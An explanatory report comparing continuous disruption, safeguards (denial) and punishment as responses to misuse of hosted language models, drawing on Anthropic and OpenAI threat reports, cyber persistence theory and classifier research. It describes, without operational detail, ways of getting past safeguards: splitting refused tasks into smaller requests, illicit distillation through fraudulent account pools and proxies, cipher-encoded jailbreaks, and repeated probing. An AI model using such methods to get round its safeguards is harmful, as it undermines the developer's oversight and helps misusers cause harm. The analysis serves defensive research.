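# Continuous monitoring and disruption of AI misuse compared with punishment after incidents

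## What developers defend against and how they can respond

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's rules. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer language models (systems like ChatGPT and Claude, which answer written requests and write software) to the public over the internet, and some users want help with fraud, hacking, propaganda or weapons. When a company blocks a group of these users, they may open new accounts and try again. The company can keep watching for attempts and disrupt each one as it appears, harden the model until attempts mostly fail, or concentrate on identifying and penalising people after they have done harm. It may combine these approaches, but the balance between them matters because its staff, money and customers' patience are limited.

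In May 2026, a classifier, a smaller program that labels requests as harmful or harmless, blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), investigators linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned all the accounts it could associate with the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that disguised its traffic, and told other AI laboratories and the authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities and had set it to send biology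 requests to more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and similar research could help in making vaccines, so the company was acting against people whose purpose it could not establish.

### Two ways of extracting a capability

Much misuse involves capability extraction, which takes two forms. In elicitation, a user gets dangerous help from the model. In illicit distillation, a user trains another model on the first model's answers to copy its abilities.

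OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an attempt at elicitation in which a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert propaganda campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. Other users respond to a refusal by splitting the task into smaller requests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who asked ChatGPT for coding help one step at a time after it blocked their direct requests for malware.

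Distillation is an ordinary technique in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher" model. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models this way (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without authorisation. The largest campaign it has measured came from operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. They added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before its final answer, then used the saved results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

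Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, counts distillation campaigns as AI misuse, alongside scams and cyberattacks. Their harm is less direct than that of scams or cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, but it also has a commercial reason to object to competitors copying its product. Toner adds that competitors cannot steal a whole model through distillation, and that public information is not enough to determine how much it helps Chinese developers.

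Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it, and Anthropic judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A person can make many forbidden requests and still get little uplift. For example, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu and its adaptation to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company estimated that the help was mainly clerical.

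### What a developer can see and do

A developer that hosts a model runs it on computers it controls, so every request and response passes through its systems. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, detection systems can examine the request, the response, the conversation so far, the user's past interactions, and the model's internal computations. Developers can also check account and payment records. In Anthropic's cases, the clues included disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, and logins through the same proxy servers that a previously banned group had used. Some leads come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with a tip from the messaging service WhatsApp.

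Developers cannot see everything their users do. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and answers. Proxy resellers sell access while hiding the real user, so the account holder is not the person typing. Anthropic found one such relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it for about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox.

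Attribution means working out which person or organisation is behind an account or operation. It may rest on a single shared detail. OpenAI (2025) linked one ChatGPT account to known hackers partly because someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address used to register it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a procedure in which attribution comes after detection and investigation and before the ban, but only "where the evidence allows". Anthropic can ban an account without it, and did so when it could not name the organisation behind a Chinese project to design an anti-torpedo weapon.

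A developer's mildest response is to refuse a single request. It can also alter an answer, end a session or send the exchange to a human reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that in severe cases it can go to the police. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an early overview from the GPT-4 period, describes warnings, temporary limits and bans for users who repeatedly trigger a filter. Developers can also require proof of identity. Anthropic's systems can do this when they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that fail. Under trusted access, a developer gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Developers can also share what they have learned with other companies and with governments, which may see parts of an operation that the developer cannot.

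Few of these steps require proof of harmful intent. A developer can ban users for breaching its terms of service, but a prosecutor would need much more than that. Anthropic banned two venom and toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, even though their projects had largely therapeutic aims and its biological classifier had let most of the work through.

All of this depends on keeping control of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, and the developer can't see their requests or close their accounts. Clifford notes that a user can disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several of Meta's openly released Llama models for under $200. That price dates from an older generation of models, but the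 developer loses oversight whatever the price. Users who are blocked elsewhere can also switch to open-weight models.

### Disruption, denial and punishment

Continuous disruption means repeatedly finding and blocking misuse attempts as they happen, without waiting for harm. It resembles persistent engagement, US Cyber Command's approach of continuously contesting opponents in cyberspace instead of relying on threats. Deterrence by denial discourages an attempt by making it look unlikely to succeed or likely to take too much effort or money. The political scientist Glenn Snyder developed this idea for military strategy. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attempt by threatening a penalty afterwards, such as prosecution, a lawsuit or sanctions.

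Both kinds of deterrence depend on what the attacker expects. A strong safeguard stops a request whatever the attacker believes, but it deters the next one only if the attacker expects to fail again. A threat of punishment has no effect on someone who doubts that anyone will identify them, or who lives where no court will act. Disruption can limit harm even when the attacker is not deterred, because it cuts the operation short, but the developer has to keep doing it.

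An account ban can disrupt misuse, deter it and punish it. It interrupts work in progress, and if bans come quickly and reliably, some people planning misuse may not start because they expect to lose their accounts before they finish. A ban also penalises the user, who loses a paid subscription and a tool that may be useful for lawful work. The penalty is lighter when the account is easy to replace, and for an organisation with a supply of spare accounts, a ban is closer to a running expense than a punishment. Alibaba's operators, for example, reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts, one of them holding nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, they quickly moved their traffic to the other.

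A ban also achieves less the later it comes. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. By then, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that worked offline. The ban stopped further help from Claude but could not remove what the group already had.

### When an attacker will try

A simple rule from the economics of crime makes the differences easier to see. An attacker tries if

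s × B > c + p × F

Here s is the chance that the attempt succeeds and B is the benefit to the attacker if it does, so the left side is the expected gain. On the right, c is the money and time the attacker spends on the attempt whether or not it works, including on accounts, proxies and stolen cards. p is the chance of being caught and punished, and F is the size of the penalty.

In an invented example, a criminal group values a piece of hacking help at $100,000 and thinks it has a 50% chance of getting it, so the expected gain, s × B, is $50,000. Trying costs $10,000. The group also thinks it has a 2% chance of receiving a penalty equivalent to $500,000, which adds $10,000 to the expected cost. The attempt is worthwhile for the group because the expected gain of $50,000 exceeds the expected cost of $20,000.

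Denial mainly lowers s, and can also raise c. If better safeguards cut the chance of success from 50% to 15%, the expected gain falls to $15,000 and the group stays away. Punishment works by raising p or F. Doubling the penalty to $1 million raises the expected cost only to $30,000, and the group still tries. If the penalty stayed at $500,000, the chance of punishment would have to rise above 8% to stop the group. A threat of punishment therefore depends heavily on attribution, because a severe penalty adds little to the expected cost if it is rarely imposed.

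Continuous disruption lowers s, because the developer may end the operation before it reaches its goal, and raises c, because every return requires new accounts and new disguises. If s falls to 30% and c rises to $25,000, the expected gain is $30,000 and the total cost is $35,000, so the attempt no longer pays. Disruption can also reduce B when a group gets only part of what it wanted, and investigations may raise p by identifying someone involved.

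The value of s depends on what counts as an attempt. One laboratory that was trying to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Anthropic reports that the vast majority failed, but some worked, and the laboratory used those for a larger campaign. If each try has an independent chance q of working, the chance that at least one of n tries works is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1% and n is 1,000, that chance is about 63%. A patient attacker can therefore get past a safeguard that stops 99.9% of requests, unless the developer recognises that the tries are related or makes each one take much more effort.

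Attackers may misjudge any term in the rule, and some care little about cost. B should also count only the gain over the attacker's next best option. The Chinese developer Zhipu, for example, gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's well-guarded Fable model. Its employees continued the campaign on an older Claude model and a competitor's system because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

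### How the practice grew, and who reports on it

Clifford's overview describes monitoring largely as a way to deal with individual users who set off a filter too often. Public reporting on organised groups began in February 2024, when OpenAI started its series of threat reports. By October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and credited the August report to a dedicated threat intelligence team (Anthropic, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described the copying of AI models by three Chinese laboratories, involving roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. By September 2026 the company was reporting on seven areas of harm, from scams to conventional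 weapons, and trying to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

Most of what outsiders know about misuse comes from these reports, and the companies choose what goes into them. Anthropic states that its September 2026 report covers notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, but these were a subset of its bans, chosen because they had enough detail to study. Misuse that nobody detected does not appear in the reports. The companies also have an interest in showing that their models are powerful and their safeguards effective, and outsiders cannot inspect the underlying conversations. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified".

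Even the developer may be unsure what an operation achieved. OpenAI based its estimate of one romance scam's takings on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and said it could not confirm the figures. In October 2026 it reported a Russian influence campaign in Latin America without disclosing the number of accounts, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. Some of their other claims held up. They boasted of tricking Peruvian schools into staging events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera, and KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event. Such checks can confirm that an operation took place but cannot show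 what share of misuse developers catch.

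## The case for continuous disruption

Two American strategists developed the main argument for continuous disruption before ChatGPT existed, in work on states hacking each other. Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist who had recently been scholar in residence at US Cyber Command, published *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* in 2017. US strategy at the time relied on restraint, backed by a threat to respond to attacks on American networks. Fischerkeller and Harknett thought this could not work, however well the government carried it out.

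### Why threats fail against small gains

The argument starts from nuclear weapons. No country could defend itself against a nuclear attack, so each had to persuade its enemies not to launch one. This kind of deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, as Harknett explains in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017). In cyberspace, something is always happening. Armies can stay on their own side of a border, but the internet connects governments, companies and criminals all the time, and an intruder can reach a target without crossing a border. Harknett calls this constant contact, and it makes threats meant to prevent contact of little use.

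Threats of punishment also need a known culprit and a proportionate penalty. Fischerkeller (2017), in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, notes that skilled intruders can hide their identity, so the defender may not know whom to punish. Even a known culprit usually takes too little at a time to justify severe retaliation. Fischerkeller and Harknett developed this point with Emily Goldman, a Cyber Command strategist, in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*. According to Perkovich's (2022) review, *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, the book describes most state hacking as a series of limited gains that the victim discovers too late to prevent, such as China's theft of aircraft designs or North Korea's cryptocurrency heists. No government would go to war over one of these, but over the years they can shift wealth and power between states. In the rule for when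 an attacker will try, the chance of punishment p and the penalty F both stay low, while the benefits add up over many operations.

Defence alone does not solve the problem either. Harknett (2017) writes in *Cyber Persistence*, "You can defend, but you cannot attrite," meaning that a defender cannot wear the attackers down. An army that fails to take a town loses soldiers and tanks, but a hacker who fails to enter a network loses some time and tries another way in. Each software update also changes what there is to attack and defend, so a defence that worked last month may not work now.

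Fischerkeller and Harknett conclude that security comes from holding the initiative. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy* (2021), they define this as continuously anticipating how others will exploit one's weaknesses while working out how to exploit theirs. Harknett told C4ISRNET that most of the work is resilience and defence, with operations against opponents when necessary.

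Fischerkeller and Harknett base their case on the American record. Over 15 years, US strategies prioritized deterring cyber operations, and the operations became more frequent and more sophisticated. Senators such as John McCain blamed weak execution. Fischerkeller and Harknett blame the strategy itself, but they also show that successive administrations deliberately kept their threats vague about which acts would bring a response and what it would be. The record is therefore weak evidence about whether a clear threat, reliably carried out, would have failed too.

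In 2018 the Department of Defense adopted a strategy called "defend forward", and Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement as its way of operating. Militaire Spectator's *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2024), a Dutch review of the book of the same name, notes that Goldman, who co-wrote the book, was responsible for Cyber Command's 2018 vision document, so the book partly defends a policy its authors helped to make. *Letter to the Editor* (Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, 2023) gives examples of the policy in practice. American teams worked with Montenegro and Ukraine on their networks, and used what they learned about Russian methods to protect US systems. In March 2022 the FBI dismantled CyclopsBlink, a large Russian network of hijacked devices, before Russia had used it against American interests.

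### Whether deterrence still has a place

Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett argue that persistent engagement is an alternative to deterrence. A defender relying on deterrence threatens to respond to certain actions in the hope that opponents will not take them, while one practicing persistent engagement acts whether or not they do. An opponent who keeps failing may eventually give up, which Harknett accepts is a deterrent effect but treats as a by-product. Deterrence is meant to prevent attacks, so an attack counts against it, whereas persistent engagement assumes that attacks will continue and aims to limit what opponents gain from them. Persistent engagement is harder to test because it predicts continued attacks. Its supporters have to show that opponents gain less than they otherwise would.

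The theory also covers how limits develop. This idea comes from Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who described "agreed battles" in which each side could escalate, saw the other hold back, and held back too. Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, uses the term "agreed competition" for a similar situation in cyberspace, in which states seek advantage through hacking but stay below the level of armed conflict. No signed agreement is needed, because each side learns the limits by seeing which operations the other tolerates and which it responds to. Fischerkeller acknowledges that these limits are still forming and that states may disagree about them.

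James Miller, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, and Neal Pollard, a former intelligence officer, accept the first part of the theory and reject the second. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), they say a more active posture is overdue. They cite press reports that Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, around the 2018 US elections. If the reports were accurate, the action reduced a risk to the elections with no obvious retaliation, whether or not it discouraged Russia from trying again.

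Miller and Pollard object to the idea of "agreed competition" because hacking is usually part of a wider dispute. North Korea attacked Sony's networks in 2014 over a film about killing its leader, and also threatened violence against cinemas. A government that looked only at the cyber part of such a dispute would neglect sanctions, indictments and diplomacy. They also think that "agreed" is a poor word for conduct the United States has called unacceptable, and that using it would make the conduct harder to oppose. Even a real agreement might not hold. They write that China kept stealing intellectual property for years after President Xi Jinping had agreed to stop.

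Miller and Pollard argue that persistent engagement must include deterrence. They say defenders should deny opponents the gains they seek, impose costs at important moments, and threaten further costs for the worst conduct. They also argue that deterrence is already part of the theory, which was meant to work without it. Fischerkeller and Harknett had argued that a state with a lasting advantage should show restraint because its weaker opponent might otherwise escalate. Miller and Pollard point out that a state that holds back for fear of the response is being deterred.

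This dispute is partly about words. If an attacker gives up after repeated failures, Miller and Pollard can call it deterrence by denial, while Harknett calls it a side effect of persistence. The two sides also disagree about where to use deterrence. In their 2021 paper, Fischerkeller and Harknett reserve it for crises and armed conflict, and say it has failed against the everyday operations below that level. Miller and Pollard want to use penalties there as well. For a company, the question is whether reporting people to the police or supporting sanctions adds anything to blocking their accounts.

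Perkovich, a nuclear and cyber policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, praises the book's analysis but doubts its remedy. He sees no clear reason for Russia, Iran or North Korea to accept limits when hacking gives them things they cannot get otherwise. If he is right, these states may learn from repeated contact how to hack more successfully without becoming more restrained.

### How well the theory fits an AI developer

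Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett wrote about states, so applying their theory to a company that sells access to a model is an analogy. Harknett predicted in 2017 that AI would become "contested space", but he was thinking about who would control the most powerful algorithms.

The analogy is strongest for illicit distillation. Operators can easily try again because they can replace the accounts they lose. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Attempts also continue after companies expose them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) notes that Anthropic accused Alibaba months after Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all described such campaigns.

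The gains from distillation accumulate, as the theory describes. A single answer from Claude is worth almost nothing to a rival laboratory, and no court would impose a serious penalty for it, but millions of answers can help train a competing model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls distillation a strategic vulnerability for the US AI industry if nobody addresses it. Fraud and propaganda work similarly, since most scam messages fail and the profit comes from sending many. New models also change the contest, as software updates do in Harknett's account, because they bring new abilities to extract and safeguards that attackers have not yet tested.

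But an AI developer owns the model that attackers are trying to misuse, which gives it a power no state has over the internet. It can retrain its classifiers or withdraw a feature overnight. When a classifier learns to recognise a technique, that technique stops working, or works less often, for everyone who uses the model. The developer still cannot wear down the attackers, but it can reduce the number of methods available to them. Cyber Command has to accept constant contact with its adversaries because a state cannot leave the internet, whereas a developer can reduce contact by putting its most dangerous capabilities behind trusted access. How much contact a developer accepts is therefore partly a commercial decision.

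Outside its own systems, the developer has much less power than a state. Cyber Command can operate in foreign networks, but a company that broke into a proxy reseller's servers would usually be committing a crime. It has to ask hosting firms, other laboratories or governments to act. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues for targeted government intervention because companies' technical defences leave significant gaps. In the theory's terms, a developer can anticipate attacks on its own weaknesses but can do little to exploit its attackers' weaknesses.

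Agreed competition is the idea that applies least well to AI misuse. It depends on tacit bargaining, which works between opponents who recognise each other, expect to keep dealing with each other, and fear what the other might do next. A fraudster with a disposable email address has no reason to care about a long-term understanding with OpenAI. A large foreign laboratory might, because it has a reputation and a business to protect, but a developer first has to establish that the laboratory is behind the accounts.

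The theory relies on deterrence for attacks as serious as armed attack, and some AI harms may be that serious. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing model weights or attacking AI infrastructure, with commitments to respond through measures such as sanctions. The government would keep the detailed policy largely classified and publish a shorter statement that was "deliberately less specific". That comes close to the vagueness that Fischerkeller and Harknett criticise in earlier US cyber strategy.

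### The working cycle

Anthropic detects and investigates misuse, attributes it, and bans those responsible. Staff then use the findings to strengthen classifiers, usage policies and product safeguards, and share what others need to know. These improvements help Anthropic detect later misuse.

Without the strengthening step, the cycle would be just a long series of bans, and a developer could investigate the same technique again and again without ever closing it off. A ban raises the cost c for one group, while a better classifier lowers the chance of success s for every group that uses the same method, including groups the company has never noticed. Persistent engagement has a similar step, in which American teams use what they learn in partners' networks to improve defences at home.

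For Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods that runs from first research on a target to the final damage. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 methods.

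Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. They added these factors instead of multiplying them, as security teams often do, so a zero on one factor does not make the whole score zero. Someone who uses Claude to write working malware therefore still gets a substantial score even when investigators know of no victim. This suits a team that wants to step in before there is a victim, but the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

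Most of the users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and about 65% wanted to make files or code harder to detect. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other method distinguished high-risk users as clearly.

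Signs that investigators traditionally rely on were much less useful. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and the number of methods used correlated about as weakly with the full score (0.27). The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, yet received the maximum score of 100. The group had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. A monitoring system that looked for users who were unusually skilled or asked about an unusually wide range of techniques could have missed it.

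The finding that attracted most attention was that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to about 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. The selection of accounts could also matter, because Anthropic included only those it could describe in detail, and its records and choice of cases may have changed over the year. The company also designed the score and applied it to its own bans. The study is useful for understanding what caught users were doing, but it cannot establish how fast misuse as a whole was growing.

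Anthropic then updated its classifiers to look for the methods that high-risk users favoured, and extended its probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal computations. It also began work on ways to recognise attacks in which the model carries out many steps on its own, because the MITRE catalogue has no entries for them. On its most capable models, it now blocks some requests as they arrive, including those to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Requests that could serve either an attacker or a defender go through a verification programme for security professionals.

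These changes follow from the findings and show the cycle working as Anthropic describes it. Guru and colleagues do not report whether successful misuse fell as a result. Finding out would require comparing similar attacks before and after the changes, which is difficult with real users because they change their methods too. The comparison is easier in a laboratory experiment.

### Patching after each attack

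Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran an early experiment of this kind on jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. Developers had announced defences that outsiders publicly broke within hours. Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each type soon after it appears, instead of aiming for a perfect defence.

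The researchers tested six types of jailbreak on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a classifier that checked incoming requests. For each type, they gave the defence as few as one successful example. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and on harmless requests. They then tested it on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions. For example, one type of jailbreak hides a request in code. The defence was given examples in a simple letter-substitution cipher or in ASCII, which represents letters as numbers, and then tested on requests in Morse code.

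After one example of each type, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to match, worked well on similar attacks but much less well on altered ones. Attackers could often escape that filter by changing the wording.

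The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues suggest caution about this result because they took the harmless requests for both training and testing from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The classifier may have done well partly because it was trained on similar requests.

Defending was also easier in the experiment than it would be in real life. The researchers assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak, which is often the hardest part. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas real attackers could study the patched system and look for what it still missed. Peng and colleagues warn that people who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it.

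*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) took the approach further with a classifier that keeps learning from unfamiliar attacks. It reached its best performance after a median of two updates, although some attacks took as many as 38. More complex attacks took longer, and the classifier's success rate against them often levelled off at a lower level. It also remained fairly accurate on familiar requests, scoring about 85% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. This matters because a classifier that forgot older attacks as it learned new ones would leave the developer no better protected.

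Fast patching also depends on someone telling the developer that a jailbreak exists. Peng and colleagues recommend rewarding outsiders who report jailbreaks, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds that outside researchers often have no way to report them. In some cases, the authorities may not wait for a patch. The same article mentions an alleged jailbreak for hacking tasks that led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

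Some harm occurs before even a quick patch, and the amount depends on the kind of misuse. Suppose scammers use a new jailbreak 200 times a day and each use does $50 of damage. That adds up to $10,000 a day, or $30,000 if the developer takes three days to respond. If the patch works as well as the one in the experiment did against altered attacks, the daily damage falls to $640. Responding within one day instead of three would prevent nearly $19,000 of damage. For fraud of this kind, a faster response is worth paying for, and a defence that sometimes fails can still prevent most of the harm.

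The same calculation has a different result when one success can do enormous damage. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate in such cases, and that it works better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges or tries minor requests before dangerous ones. A patch the next day would stop other people from using the same jailbreak to get help with a biological weapon, but it would do nothing about the person who already had the answer.

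## The case for making attempts fail

When a single successful request could contribute to a catastrophe, the safeguard has to stop the first attempt, because a patch the next day would be too late. Strategists call this approach denial. Glenn Snyder contrasted it with punishment in a 1959 monograph, *Deterrence by Punishment and Denial*, and returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). A state can deter an invasion through punishment, by threatening to do the invader far more damage than the conquest would be worth, or through denial, by having enough troops at the border to make the conquest fail.

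Snyder's 1961 book also separates deterrence, which influences an opponent's decision before an attack, from defence, which limits the damage if the attack happens anyway. Kirkus Reviews notes in its review of the book that the same weapons served both purposes until long-range bombers and nuclear weapons arrived. An army at the border can both discourage an invasion and fight it, while a nuclear missile can punish an invader but does little to hold the territory. Safeguards on an AI model are like the army because they can block a dangerous request even if they have not discouraged anyone.

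*Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) argues that Western strategists have studied punishment in detail but remain muddled about denial and its effects. With AI models, it is easy to confuse blocking attacks with deterring them. A test in which a safeguard stops 95% of attacks measures blocking, but gives little evidence of how many people will give up or never try.

### What an attacker has to notice

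The main advantage of blocking misuse over punishing it is that blocking does not require identifying the person responsible. A classifier can reject a request for help with a nerve agent without any information about who sent it, so it works equally well on a fraudster with a disposable email address and a government agency hiding behind a proxy reseller.

Deterring an unidentified attacker is harder than blocking one, because deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of s, the chance of success. Someone who has never tested a well-guarded model may overestimate s and try anyway. After a few failures, an attacker may lower the estimate and give up, as Zhipu's employees did with Anthropic's Fable model. But an attacker who runs thousands of automated attempts at almost no cost may have little reason to stop.

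Clear refusals help deter people, but they also show attackers which requests fail, and attackers can keep adjusting those requests until one works. A developer can limit this by banning people who probe its safeguards, or by publicizing its test results while revealing little about individual decisions. Even after getting past the safeguards, attackers without scientific training may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

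### Layers of protection

Most developers start with refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. They can add separate classifiers that check requests and answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that also checks identities, suspends and then bans suspicious users, and reports the worst cases to the police. It pays outsiders for jailbreaks and retrains its models against new ones every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay.

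A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data or erasing it after training. Clymer and colleagues are cautious about both methods, because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses and researchers have managed to undo current techniques for erasing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between arguing that a model is safe to release because it is incapable of giving serious help with an attack and arguing that its safeguards will prevent misuse. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer needs the second argument.

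Identity checks make bans harder to escape, because a second passport is much harder to get than a new email address. Developers can also use these checks to offer trusted access, where a verified user such as a university virologist might get answers that are refused to everyone else. This allows stricter safeguards on the public model without stopping legitimate research, though verified users may share their accounts, lose control of them or turn out to be dangerous themselves.

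These layers work less well against illicit distillation, because a copier can learn a lot from answers to harmless questions. The security specialist Eric Rescorla doubts that developers can exclude all distillation traffic (*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers can limit how many requests each account makes and look for unusual patterns, but copying requests make up a tiny part of all traffic. One campaign against Anthropic involved more than 3 million exchanges, while OpenAI was reportedly handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025.

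A limit on requests still raises a copier's costs, even if the developer bans no accounts. If each account can make 100 requests a day, a copier who wants 3 million answers within 30 days needs 1,000 accounts working at full capacity.

Developers can also reduce what a copier learns from each answer. Some models reason at length before replying, and the record of that reasoning is valuable training material, so a developer can show users only a summary. In the attacker's rule, this lowers B, the benefit of a successful attempt. The protection is incomplete because users can ask a model to explain its reasoning in the answer, which Alibaba's operators did in every request they sent to Claude. Summaries also make it harder for honest users to check how a model reached its conclusion.

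### Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on blocking comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it listed purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry as permitted. The researchers had a language model without safety training write requests and answers of both kinds, added translated and reworded versions, and used them all to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier rechecks the answer each time the model adds a word or part of a word, and can stop the answer partway through.

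Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. A complex scientific process has many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them. Suppose an attacker needs ten detailed answers and has a 60% chance of getting each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it would probably work on all ten.

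To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary requests people sent to Claude, so Anthropic could not have sold it as a product.

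A later version was much more practical. In automated tests on chemical weapons questions, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model that relied on refusal training, and fewer than 5% succeeded once the researchers added the classifiers. With them, the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and cost 23.7% more to run. The 3,000 hours of human testing covered only the prototype, so those results should not be combined with these figures. Automated attacks cannot adapt to a new defence as determined people can.

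Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system after further testing exposed weaknesses. The danger in an answer can be visible only alongside the request that produced it, so the new classifier reads the two together. To reduce computing, a probe first screens every exchange using computations the model already makes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. The new system needs 3.5% as much computing as the researchers' version of the older design.

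In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests, or about one in 2,000. The first paper reported 0.38%, but the new design accounts for only part of the drop, since the older design refused 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. Some of the flagged requests must have been dangerous, so the share of wrongful refusals is lower than 0.05%. That share is probably higher for people who work in chemistry or biology.

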